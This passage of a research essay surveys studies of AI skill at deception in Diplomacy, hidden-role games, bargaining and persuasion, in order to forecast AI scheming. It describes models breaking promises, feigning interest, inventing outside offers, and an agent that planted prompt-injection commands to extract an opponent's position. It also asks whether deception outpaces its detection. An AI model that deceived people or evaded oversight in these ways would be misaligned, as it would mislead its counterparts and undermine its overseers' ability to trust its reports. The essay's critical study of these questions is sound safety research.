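Premeditation is harder to establish, because a promise followed by a betrayal looks the same whether Cicero planned the betrayal when it made the promise or found a better move afterwards. Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect relationships over the course of a game, which makes a plot lasting several turns unlikely. Within a single turn, researchers could distinguish the two cases by comparing each promise with Cicero's plan at the time. Wongkamjan and colleagues' measure compares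 promises only with final orders, so it can't distinguish a lie from a change of plan.

Cicero's developers built it to avoid lying, so its low rate of broken commitments is weak evidence of how well a program could have lied in 2022 if its developers had wanted it to.

### General language models

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets any language model play the full game from a prompt. The prompt describes the board in text, gives details for each unit, such as the nearest enemies, and lists every legal move. Each model played France in 20 games against six opponents, all played by Devstral-Small, a small open-weight model. The models had three rounds of messages before each set of moves, and the games stopped in the game year 1925.

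OpenAI's o3 scored highest, narrowly ahead of Kimi-K2, and larger models generally did better. But the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid, even though the prompt listed the legal moves. The models also played timidly. When Duffy and colleagues gave Devstral-Small a more aggressive prompt, it won nine of ten games as France instead of three. A weak result from a plain prompt may understate a model's ability, so it is harder to tell when models reached a given level. No people played in these games, so the scores, like those from the poker tournaments among models, only compare the models with one another.

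Duffy and colleagues then counted broken promises in eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o picked out a promise from the messages, and another judged whether the next orders kept it. Overall, the models broke 35 to 51% of their promises. They broke 60 to 78% of promises to support another player's unit or join an attack, but 10 to 30% of promises to stay neutral. These figures are shares of promises, so they can't be compared with Wongkamjan and colleagues' shares of messages.

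Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models had learned which promises would most limit their freedom, but incompetence would produce much the same pattern. To keep a promise of support, a model must write a valid support order, and the models often failed at this. To keep a promise of neutrality, it can simply order its units to hold, as Mistral-Small did with 59% of its units under an early prompt. Because the judge also counted failure to act as a broken promise, these numbers are weak evidence of skill at deception.

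In a separate, more direct test of persuasion, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win them over using a particular method. Lies and sincere apologies worked markedly better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. However, Mistral-Small played all the other powers, and a small model's gullibility is weak evidence of how a person would respond.

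Sending messages may even have hurt the models that planned best. Yao, Wang and colleagues' *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested models with and without negotiation. In the four-agent tests, OpenAI's o1 finished with 17 supply centres without negotiation and 10 with it. GPT-4o went from 15 to 17, and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 16. Other players accepted 67% of o1's proposals, the highest share of any model, so its drop wasn't due to players refusing to deal with it.

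Yao and colleagues think that handling many conversations disrupted o1's reasoning. Duffy and colleagues found a similar result with o3, which beat Kimi-K2 by a statistically significant 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 with them, a difference that could be chance. They suggest instead that friendly relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. Cicero avoids both problems because its planner chooses the moves and the language model only writes the messages.

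To compare how models and people negotiate, Li and colleagues took 1,000 rounds of negotiation from human games, had three small models write replies in place of one player, and counted eight tactics, including compliments, apologies and discussion of moves. All three models reassured their partners and shared personal thoughts less than people did. Training on 18,420 messages from people who were gaining territory brought the models closer to the human pattern. But the models didn't play any games, so sounding more like successful negotiators may not have made them more persuasive.

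Newer models have also played Diplomacy-style games, again without human players. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play on a map of ancient China, each with the character of a different state.

### One interval with an end and one without

The interval for moves depends mostly on where it starts.

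| Skill | Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | Diplomat, 1988 | Diplodocus and Cicero, 2022 | 34 years |
| Moves | Albert, 2009 | Diplodocus and Cicero, 2022 | 13 years |
| Moves | DipNet, 2019 | Diplodocus and Cicero, 2022 | 3 years |
| Messages in English | Cicero, 2022 | no date yet | open |

Albert is probably the most useful starting point, though its date alone doesn't show that it played at weak human level. The 13 years from Albert would be close to the 11 for limit hold'em and the 15 for Stratego. The three years from DipNet are more like the short final stretch in poker, since DipNet could already imitate people. Ending with SearchBot in 2021 would shorten both Diplomacy intervals by a year.

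For messages, 2022 is a reasonable start because Cicero could pass as a person in fast games. Wongkamjan and colleagues' games in 2024 showed that Cicero was well below human level at persuasion, but it was by then two years old, and a better program could have been built. In October 2026 the interval was still open after almost four years. Part of that time may reflect a lack of suitable tests, and a current language model combined with a planner like Cicero's might already match expert negotiators.

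To date the end of the move from novice to expert in Diplomacy messages, researchers would need to test messages separately from moves. They could have the same planner advise every player, let people write some of the messages and a model write the others, and hide who wrote which. If the model persuaded people as often as expert players did, the test would provide that end date. To date skill at deception in particular, researchers would also have to record each writer's plan whenever they made a promise, and the model would have to be free to lie.

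## Dating hidden-role games: Avalon, Werewolf and Among Us

In 2019 a specialised program outplayed people on an Avalon website, but it couldn't talk. Language models have been playing hidden-role games in conversation since 2023, mostly against one another. A January 2026 comparison of their lies with people's is too small to show which are better. The move from novice to expert play in these games therefore has a rough start date but no end date.

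### Avalon without conversation

Avalon players reveal a lot through their actions. In the five-player game, three players are loyal and two are spies who know each other. Players take turns proposing a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes openly on the proposal. If a majority approves, each spy on the team can secretly sabotage the mission. Everyone then learns how many players sabotaged it, but not which ones. The spies win after three failed missions, and the loyal side wins after three successful ones unless a spy then identifies Merlin.

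*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepRole, a program that learned Avalon by self-play, using methods adapted from the poker program DeepStack. Poker players hide only their cards and bet in public, but Avalon players also act in secret, so DeepRole had to work out who had probably done what.

Five players can hold the roles in 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways, counting one Merlin, one assassin, one other spy and two ordinary loyal players. DeepRole gives each assignment of roles ρ a probability in proportion to

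b(ρ) × C(h, ρ) × Π π_i(h, ρ),

where h is everything the players have seen so far and b(ρ) is the starting probability, 1/60. C is 0 if those events make the assignment impossible and 1 otherwise. The last term multiplies, over all players, the probability π_i that player *i* would have acted as they did if they held the role that ρ gives them. DeepRole takes these probabilities from its own strategy.

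For example, suppose Ann and Ben go on the first mission and one person sabotages it.

1. In 18 of the 60 assignments, both are loyal. Those assignments are now impossible and drop to zero.
2. In 36 assignments exactly one of them is a spy, and in six both are.
3. If spies sabotage a mission 80% of the time, a single sabotage has a probability of 0.8 with one spy on the team and 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 with two.
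4. To an outside observer, the probability that Ann is a spy rises from 40% to (18 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.32)/(36 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.32), or about 53%.

DeepRole needs the first step because the rest of the formula treats each player separately. Without that step, the formula would leave some probability on Ann and Ben both being loyal, a case in which nobody sabotaged the mission. The same calculation helps a spy deceive by showing how much suspicion a sabotage would bring, and a spy may do better to let an early mission succeed.

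DeepRole outperformed human players on a popular Avalon website, both as a teammate and as an opponent. But Serrino and colleagues left out conversation, and people usually spend much of the game defending themselves and accusing others. The website's users were also not selected for expertise. The result is evidence of casual-level play or somewhat better, in a version of the game where nobody has to lie aloud. Few researchers had worked on Avalon before, so there is no period of gradual improvement to measure. As with Liar's Poker, a method from poker produced a capable player almost at once.

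### Language models start talking

In 2023 Aidan O'Gara published *Hoodwinked*, a text game in the style of Mafia for language models. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that stronger models deceived better in the game because they argued more persuasively. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 lied convincingly in it but that the models were poor at catching liars.

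Two other early projects had language models play Werewolf. In 2023 Yuzhuang Xu and colleagues used prompted agents that spoke in a random order. Zelai Xu and colleagues then added reinforcement learning to improve the agents' strategy. Agents could still make speeches that told the other players nothing useful. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent regrets the previous night's death and urges everyone to find the seer and the witch quickly.

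Zelai Xu and colleagues also put people and agents in the same games and compared how often each won. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) object in *Hidden in Plain Text* that the players had to speak in turn, which may favour language models and restricts how people normally argue. Mixed games are still a better test than games among models, because the agents have to fool people. But overall win rates don't isolate skill at lying, and when the strength of the human players is unknown, they can show at most that the agents play at a casual level.

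*Werewolf Arena* (2024), by Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, let models bid for the next turn to speak, which made conversation less rigid. Some models were better at persuasion and others at deduction. The scores covered wins and eliminations rather than individual lies, and ranked models only against one another.

### Deception Elo

In 2025 Golechha and Garriga-Alonso published a text version of Among Us and a measure called Deception Elo, which uses the Elo system to rate a model's play as an impostor. Usefully, the scale has no ceiling, but an impostor can win without lying well, either by killing players when nobody is looking or because the crew votes out the wrong player.

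Ahn and colleagues show that much of the game takes place outside the conversation. They built a version of Among Us in the video game Minecraft for models that process images as well as text, with two impostors among eight players. Impostors that could see only what was in front of them made no kills in ten games, so the main experiments gave players a full map. Across models, camouflage, such as pretending to work on a task, most clearly separated winning impostors from losing ones. Some of the best impostors relied mainly on false statements instead, and a rating based on wins would not distinguish them from those that relied on camouflage.

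Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tested whether deception can be detected inside a model. Ahn and colleagues report that it was detectable from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing its answer. A researcher with access to those numbers may therefore catch a model that fools every other player. Game results don't measure how well a model can hide deception from such a researcher.

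### Does deceiving improve faster than detecting?

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) summarizes Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's results as showing that reasoning-oriented models often do well at producing deception but lag at detecting it. Agarwal and colleagues propose more generally that deception scales faster than detection. If this is right, crude deceivers could become hard to catch before other models become good at catching them.

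The game's design may produce part of the gap. Impostors know all the roles from the start, while crewmates must infer them. A crewmate who correctly identifies an impostor still has only one vote and must convince others. In Milkowski and Weninger's 1,100 games of Among Us, crews that ejected more players were more likely to win, but the number of discussions and the length of messages made almost no difference. Better reasoning could therefore raise an impostor's win rate more than a crewmate's, even if it improved lying and lie detection equally.

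Models can also believe one another too readily. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 40 configurations of open-weight models read records of Werewolf games from a villager's point of view. Each rated its suspicion of two players on a scale from −3 to +3, read a message in which one accused the other, and then reported how its suspicion had changed. When a model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by 0.94 points if the accuser was a villager and 0.96 if the accuser was a wolf.

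This equal treatment is more reasonable than it looks, since a listener who has mistaken a wolf for a villager has no obvious reason to discount the wolf's accusation. The mistake is trusting the wolf in the first place, and larger models made it less often. Before the accusation, the smallest models rated true wolves 0.8 points more suspicious than true villagers, while models above 10 billion parameters rated them about 1.3 points more suspicious. Models of at least 30 billion parameters also resisted accusations from wolves they already distrusted. Detection improved with size in this study, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure whether lying improved faster.

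WOLF, a benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, measures the two skills in the same games. Eight agents play Werewolf, and after each statement the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive while the listeners judge it. Werewolves won 70 of the 100 games, villagers won ten, and 20 had no winner. Agarwal and colleagues report that the listeners were 52% accurate, although the counts in their table give 57%. The speakers recorded 72% of the judged statements as deceptive, so a listener who called every statement deceptive would have beaten both figures.

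But these labels don't reliably show who was lying. Villagers marked 71% of their own statements as deceptive and werewolves marked 76%, apparently because villagers counted hedging and withholding information. The agents plainly did not agree on what counted as deception. The published figures are also inconsistent. According to the summary, werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns, but the table lists 56 deceptive statements out of 74. WOLF is therefore weak evidence that the agents were good at deception.

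Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested the same eight roles as WOLF and got the opposite result. Gemini 3 Pro played every seat in 500 games under standard rules, and the villagers won 73% of them. The seer, who can check one player's role each night, announced the results openly, and the doctor protected the seer every night. The villagers could then rely on the seer's information instead of judging who sounded honest. The two tests used different rules and models, so comparing them can't establish why the results differ. It does show that werewolves don't win at a high rate whenever language models play, and their success in WOLF may be due more to disorganised villagers than to skilful lies.

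Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues then changed the rules to weaken the seer's strategy, which lowered the villagers' win rate to 57%. Under the new rules, they ran 31,472 games among eight models on Game Arena, the platform that also hosted the poker tournament. They adjusted the ratings for role and estimated how much each model gained or lost in each role, with zero as the break-even point.

| Model | Werewolf rating, % | 95% interval |
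|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.10 | −0.01 to +0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.36 | −0.67 to −0.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12 | −1.72 to −0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31 | −1.98 to −0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 | −4.33 to −3.01 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23 | −6.05 to −4.41 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28 | −6.17 to −4.39 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78 | −7.93 to −5.63 |

The two Gemini models did well both as werewolves and on the villagers' side, and GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning were weaker as the seer, who has to share private information without attracting suspicion. Google's researchers balanced the rules by watching Gemini 3 Pro play itself, which might have favoured that model. Still, the leading models were not much stronger as werewolves than as villagers, which suggests that they had not become much better at deceiving than at detecting deception.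 Ahn and colleagues likewise found that models that did well as impostors tended to do well as crewmates.

The evidence for a gap between models' skill at deceiving and their skill at detecting deception is therefore mixed. Several studies found a gap, but general ability appears to raise both skills, and a high win rate for impostors can reflect the rules or a weak crew. None of these studies tracks both skills across successive models against opponents of fixed strength, which would be necessary to show which skill improves faster.

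### Vague answers and outright lies

Milkowski and Weninger distinguish three ways an impostor can mislead the crew. An impostor that claims to have been in the medical bay when it was somewhere else is falsifying. One that mentions finishing its tasks but leaves out a killing nearby is concealing. One that says it was near the storage room but didn't really see what happened is equivocating, which means giving a vague answer that commits it to very little.

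Researchers ran 1,100 games in which Llama 3.2 controlled every player, with four to eight players and varying numbers of impostors. Gemini then sorted the messages into types. Of the deceptive messages, 91.2% were equivocation, 2.2% falsification and 0.7% concealment, and the rest were missing or unclassifiable. The mix of types didn't reliably predict who won.

Milkowski and Weninger suggest that training against false statements leads models to mislead through vagueness, as a safer option than lying. If so, a model may be able to lie better than its play shows, which would make that ability harder to date. But equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who had no killing to hide, so the classifier may have picked up a small model's generally vague way of talking. Its labels matched human ones on 86% of a 50-message sample, so the main problem is probably that the category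 covers too much ordinary speech, not that the classifier misapplied it.

The number of equivocal messages also rose with the number of ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to growing suspicion. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, which produce more messages of every kind. A rise in the share of messages that were equivocal would be better evidence that impostors become evasive under pressure.

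It is also unclear whether vagueness works better than lying. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that omissions are harder for other players to detect than fabrications, but in their table listeners flagged 57.5% of omissions and only 40.1% of fabrications. Because there were just 28 fabrications and the speakers chose the labels, this difference doesn't prove that bold lies succeed, but it does remove the main support for the claim that subtle ones do.

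### GPT-4o and human players

Kao and colleagues made the most direct comparison between models' deception and people's. They simulated 35 games of Mafia in which GPT-4o played all ten seats, two of them mafia, and each agent chose when to write instead of waiting for a turn. They compared these with 28 games from an existing collection, whose players were paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. GPT-4-Turbo then read the daytime discussion and votes from each game, with the roles of eliminated players removed, and tried to name the two mafia members.

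The detector read each game several times, first up to the end of day one, then up to the end of day two, and so on. The table shows how often it correctly named at least one mafia member.

| Transcript runs to | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 11 of 35 (31%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Day 2 | 18 of 35 (51%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Day 3 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Day 4 | 7 of 9 (78%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
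| All transcripts | 58 of 111 (52.3%) | 51 of 87 (58.6%) |

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people in these games. The detector found the human mafia more often overall, but the difference is only 6.3 percentage points. If the 198 transcripts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 8 points in the humans' favour to 20 in GPT-4o's. But they aren't, because the same game appears up to four times. Counting games instead of transcripts (35 and 28) widens the interval to roughly 18 points in the humans' favour and 31 in GPT-4o's.

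On day four the result reverses, and the detector catches GPT-4o more often. Only 17 games lasted that long, so the reversal proves nothing by itself. But it contradicts Kao and colleagues' statement that the result holds regardless of the number of days. Day four is also when a liar has had to keep up the story for longest.

Part of the difference also comes from group size. Two random guesses among ten players include at least one of two mafia members 1 − (8/10 × 7/9) = 38% of the time. The human games had slightly fewer players on average, which raises the chance rate to 40%. The detector beat chance by 14.5 points on GPT-4o's games and by 18.3 on the human ones, which narrows the gap to less than four points.

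The GPT-4o and human transcripts were hard to compare because their lengths differed so much. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words, while human players' messages averaged six. GPT-4o games also had more messages, so they ran to about 29,500 words each, compared with about 430 for human games. Kao and colleagues argued that the length did not confuse the detector, because its accuracy rose as the transcripts grew. But later days in a game also bring new votes and deaths, which could raise accuracy even if the added length made the transcripts harder to classify.

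The design also makes it easy for a GPT-4o mafia member to blend in, because every bystander is GPT-4o too and writes in the same style. These games don't test how GPT-4o would do against human players, where it might give itself away in its first long paragraph or might out-argue everyone.

Finally, the human players were a weak standard. Kao and colleagues had to discard 16 of the original 44 games because players hadn't voted or had technical trouble. The remaining players were paid volunteers who typed a few words at a time, and nothing suggests they were practised liars. The results are consistent with GPT-4o being somewhat better than such players at avoiding detection, about equal, or worse.

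### How far the models have got

Language models clearly meet the standard for legal play. They follow the rules of Werewolf and Among Us and make false claims that serve their side, with some lapses. In an early version of Kao and colleagues' game, a mafia agent treated the night vote on whom to kill as the daytime vote, and the researchers had to reword the prompt to prevent this. Recent models plausibly play at a casual level, but the comparison with paid players doesn't establish that they do.

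These tests hardly measure the ways experts deceive. Song and colleagues collected more than 80 games from *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf programme with 48 players. In one game, a wolf posing as a protective villager defended himself by describing what the wolves would do if he were one of them. In the same speech, he signalled to a hidden partner when to reveal himself and whom to kill next. To do this, he had to plan several nights ahead.

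Song and colleagues turned these games into multiple-choice questions with nine options each. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the choice of the game's outstanding player on the winning side. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72%, GPT-5 scored 60%, and about half the models scored below 50%. On questions about spotting or using deception, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.5% and GPT-5 scored 52.5%. These scores are far above the 11% expected from guessing, but they don't show how well the models would play in the programme itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped to write the questions, which may have given it an advantage. A model could also lose marks for choosing a good move that the human winner didn't make.

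None of these studies has a language model lie to expert players in live games, so none shows that language models play at expert level, let alone above it. Counting from the first talking agents in 2023, about three years had passed by October 2026 without a demonstration of expert play. The count should perhaps start later, because those agents could play legally but may not have reached even weak human level. For specialised programs that don't converse, more than seven years have passed since DeepRole, but without a test against experts, we can't infer much from that figure about how hard the remaining step is.

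A test of skill at lying would need fewer rounds than one in poker. If a model and an expert took turns as a werewolf against equally strong villagers, with win rates near 50%, detecting a difference of ten percentage points with 80% reliability would take about 390 games each. Each game would need a full table of experts, and the model would have to match their style of writing or speech closely enough that they couldn't recognize it as the machine and vote it out.

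## Dating negotiation: bargaining and persuasion

Expert play is harder to date in negotiation than in the other three domains. Negotiators have no world champion or rating list, and every study sets its own rules, so scores can't be compared across studies. Even a high score may not involve deception, since an honest deal can benefit both sides. The firmest date is for persuasion, which is only one part of negotiating. In experiments that began in October 2025, general language models changed people's minds more than champion debaters did. No comparable result against experts exists for bargaining over goods or prices, where the other side also has something to lose.

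### Books, hats and a ball

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a specialised program to bargain in English. Two players divide five to seven items, which are worth 10 points in total to each player, but neither knows how the other values each item. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. The program first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between paid online workers, then practised against a fixed copy of itself. Before sending a message, it drafted ten candidates, simulated how the conversation might end after each, and chose the one with the highest expected score.

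The program sometimes feigned interest in items that were worth nothing to it. In one game, the players had four books, two hats and a ball to divide. Each hat was worth 5 points to the program, and the other items were worth nothing. For the person, each book was worth 1 point, and the ball and each hat were worth 2. The program first demanded everything except the ball. The person refused, also misleadingly, saying the ball was worth nothing to them. The program then offered to take only the hats, and the person accepted.

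| Division | Program's points | Person's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening demand: person gets only the ball | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Final deal: program gets both hats, person gets the rest | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Alternative: one hat each, person gets the rest | 5 | 8 | 13 |

The final deal looked like a large concession, but it gave the person only 4 points more than the opening demand and took none from the program. If the program had admitted at the start that it wanted only the hats, the person could have demanded one of them in return for agreeing. The feint left the program with 5 more points than that outcome would have, and the person with 2 fewer. It also produced the highest total, so a study that measured only joint gains would count this deal as excellent cooperation.

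People in the training conversations were generally honest, so a program that only imitated them would rarely mislead anyone. A program that also simulates the rest of the conversation can pick a misleading message because it leads to more points in the simulations. Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases of feigned interest but don't count them, so we can't tell how many points the tactic earned.

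They tested four versions of the program against online workers, who thought they were bargaining with other people. Failed negotiations count as zero.

| Version | Program's score | Person's score | Deals agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With practice | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With simulation | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The last version was the only one to outscore its human partners, and it led 8.0 to 7.1 in the deals it closed. But it often just repeated its demand, and many people chose to walk away with nothing. The version with simulation alone earned more points than the last version but slightly fewer than its partners. Which version negotiated better depends on whether one counts points earned or opponents beaten. Neither matched the 6.0 points that people averaged when bargaining with one another. The program therefore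 played at a roughly casual level in 2017, in a very small game against people who were paid 15 cents a conversation.

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has run since 2010, but in its early contests programs exchanged structured offers without any words. Lewis and colleagues note that such research compared programs with one another rather than with people. ANAC therefore shows that automated bargaining existed by 2010, but not how well those programs could have talked a person into a bad deal.

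### Separating lies from other advantages

General language models were easy to deceive at first. *Negotiating with LLMS* (Schneider, Haag and Kruse, 2023) describes experiments in which people tried to buy a car from a language model that had been told to bargain hard and given a lowest acceptable price. When one buyer said he wanted the car for a holiday in Vietnam, the model agreed that vehicles could be much cheaper there. Buyers who invented such stories could get it to go well below its limit.

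*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) had models bargain with each other on a platform called NegotiationArena. GPT-4 was the best overall of four models, but it still made strange mistakes. A GPT-4 buyer given a very high valuation of the item answered the seller's first price with a higher one in 41% of trials.

In the platform's most direct test of misrepresentation, a prompt told GPT-4 to fake desperation and beg, which raised its payoff by 20% against an ordinary GPT-4. The false claim of need may account for only part of the gain, because the prompt also called for persistent pleading and no version of the agent pleaded honestly. The opponent, another copy of GPT-4, may also be easier to persuade than a person with money at stake.

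A second prompt told the model to be "cunning and sly" and to insult its opponent. This mostly tested aggression rather than cunning. In a game about dividing $100, the agent with this prompt got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff hardly changed because more negotiations failed.

Other gains needed no deception. In Bianchi and colleagues' price negotiations, the seller's opening price had a correlation of 0.716 with the final price, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. The models also tended to split the difference between the last two offers. If both players keep doing this after the seller asks *s* and the buyer offers *b*, the price settles at

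(s + 2b)/3.

If a seller opens at 60 and the buyer counters with 45, they settle at 50. Opening at 75 against the same counteroffer raises the final price to 55, so the seller gains 5 without saying anything false.

Warmth and preparation also help. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on an MIT-run competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and played about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job offer. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but earned less from each one. More dominant agents earned more per deal but created less value for the two sides combined.

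Before negotiating, the overall winner worked out its priorities, its walk-away price and what the other side probably wanted. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, and its opponents rated the experience among the best in the competition.

The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made the opposing agent reveal its bargaining position, an attack known as prompt injection. This is more like a software exploit than a convincing lie, and it wouldn't work on a person. Vaccaro and colleagues did not measure ordinary misrepresentation. They had also collected only 1,550 negotiations between agents and people, about six per agent, when they needed at least 100 per agent for a reliable ranking. Because every agent used the same model, the competition compares their instructions and can't show how quickly models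 improve.

Models sometimes lie about their position without being prompted to. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that some models, most often OpenAI's o4-mini, invented outside alternatives, such as a better offer from somebody else. This is a standard bargaining lie, but finding it in a transcript doesn't show that it improved the deal. The same models lacked much of the human repertoire. Active listening and asking about the other side's needs made up 30% of human strategies but less than 5% of any model's.

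*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), the most recent of these studies, measures what agreements are worth after they take effect. Agents run six simulated countries and negotiate tariffs and market shares once a year for five years. A country may promise more exports than it can produce, in which case the simulation delivers less. The score is an index from 0 to 100 that combines growth, inflation, unemployment and trade.

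An agent working from a plain prompt reached agreement in 75% of its negotiations but scored only 57.1. Kong and colleagues' own agent, which recorded how earlier deals had turned out, scored 68.8. Over 20 consecutive games, its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that kept no memory between games finished at 65.2. Most of that gap probably comes from learning which partners and products delivered. Countries in TradeWar can hide their needs from one another, so agents could misrepresent them, but the study doesn't measure whether they did. It also includes no human players. Although the study appeared in October 2026, its agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so it is a poor guide to the best models of that date.

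### Persuasion: AI against debaters and canvassers

The strongest evidence of expert performance comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, online participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a persuader. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system.

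The human experts included 56 debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Each shift in the table is relative to a control group that chatted about something neutral.

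| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

Every interval lies well above zero, which meets the standard for proven superiority, at least in typed conversations with strangers. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, and they still trailed by 4.1 points.

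The AI's advantage came largely from speed and length. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to similar lengths and delays, it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). But the limited AI sent an average of 6.4 messages per conversation to the debaters' 4.7, so the tie doesn't show that its individual messages were as persuasive as theirs.

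In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

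### How much depended on false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues used software to extract factual claims from the conversations and check them against the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, or 75% when counting only accurate claims. The researchers didn't vary the truth of the claims experimentally, so they can't say how much of the effect came from false ones.

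Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If the association is causal, a false claim helped about as much as a true one, and the share of the persuasive effect that came from false claims would roughly match the share of claims that were false. That share varied widely across models, some of which were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less accurate.

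Earlier experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body where several of the same researchers work, found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that this doesn't mean false claims persuade better. A model made to produce more facts may run out of true ones.

Such errors aren't necessarily strategic deception, because a model may give a wrong figure when it has no better one. The experiments didn't test whether models chose false claims on purpose. The models were prompted to supply information, and the persuaders had no secret aim to protect.

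The listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly the listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up, so a persuader didn't need to be skilled at concealing false claims. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and listeners, unlike villagers in Werewolf, had no reason to look for contradictions. Expert persuasion would help a system deceive, because it could make a false account more convincing, but it doesn't show that the system could keep that account consistent while someone was checking it.

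### Dates for bargaining and persuasion

| Skill | Type of system | Start | Expert level | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining in words | Specialised | 2017, roughly casual level | no date yet | open, about 9 years |
| Bargaining in words | General models | 2023, easily deceived | no date yet | open, about 3 years |
| Persuasion by text | General models | 2023, near the level of ordinary people | late 2025 | 2 to 3 years |

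The end of the persuasion interval is well supported, but its start is vague. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which some language models, including GPT-4 from 2023, approached or surpassed the persuasiveness of ordinary people. Starting the interval there may make it too short, because weaker models came first. It could also be too long, because models may have overtaken experts before October 2025. Until then, it was unclear how they compared with skilled and well-paid persuaders.

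The dates for bargaining are much less well supported. Researchers have largely turned to general models since 2017, so the nine years since then don't show that expert bargaining is hard for specialised programs. The three-year figure for general models rests on tests of old or small models, which mostly bargained with one another. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators might do better against AI than their debaters and canvassers did. A current model might already match such negotiators, but outside Diplomacy there is hardly any evidence about how well it could deceive them.

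## Checking whether skill at deceptive games carries over to scheming

The dates for poker, Diplomacy, hidden-role games and negotiation can help forecast scheming only if some of the things that made AI systems better at those skills also make them better at scheming. Delays to past tram lines help predict delays to the next one because they have similar causes, such as planning disputes and optimistic budgets.

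Models that are good at deceptive games could also be good at scheming for two reasons. The first is general ability, since a model that reasons better and remembers more may do better at almost everything, including lying. The second is a specific skill at deception, such as keeping track of what each listener believes. If that skill exists, models that do well at one deceptive game should also do better at others than models of equal general ability. If general ability explains the whole link, chess or programming might forecast scheming as well as Werewolf does, leaving little reason to prefer deceptive games as a reference class.

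### Six differences between games and scheming

Games are a "fast guide" if some feature of them helped AI systems master them sooner than they would master scheming. A forecast based on games would then predict competent scheming too early. Games are a "slow guide" if some feature made them take longer to master than scheming would, which would make the forecast too late.

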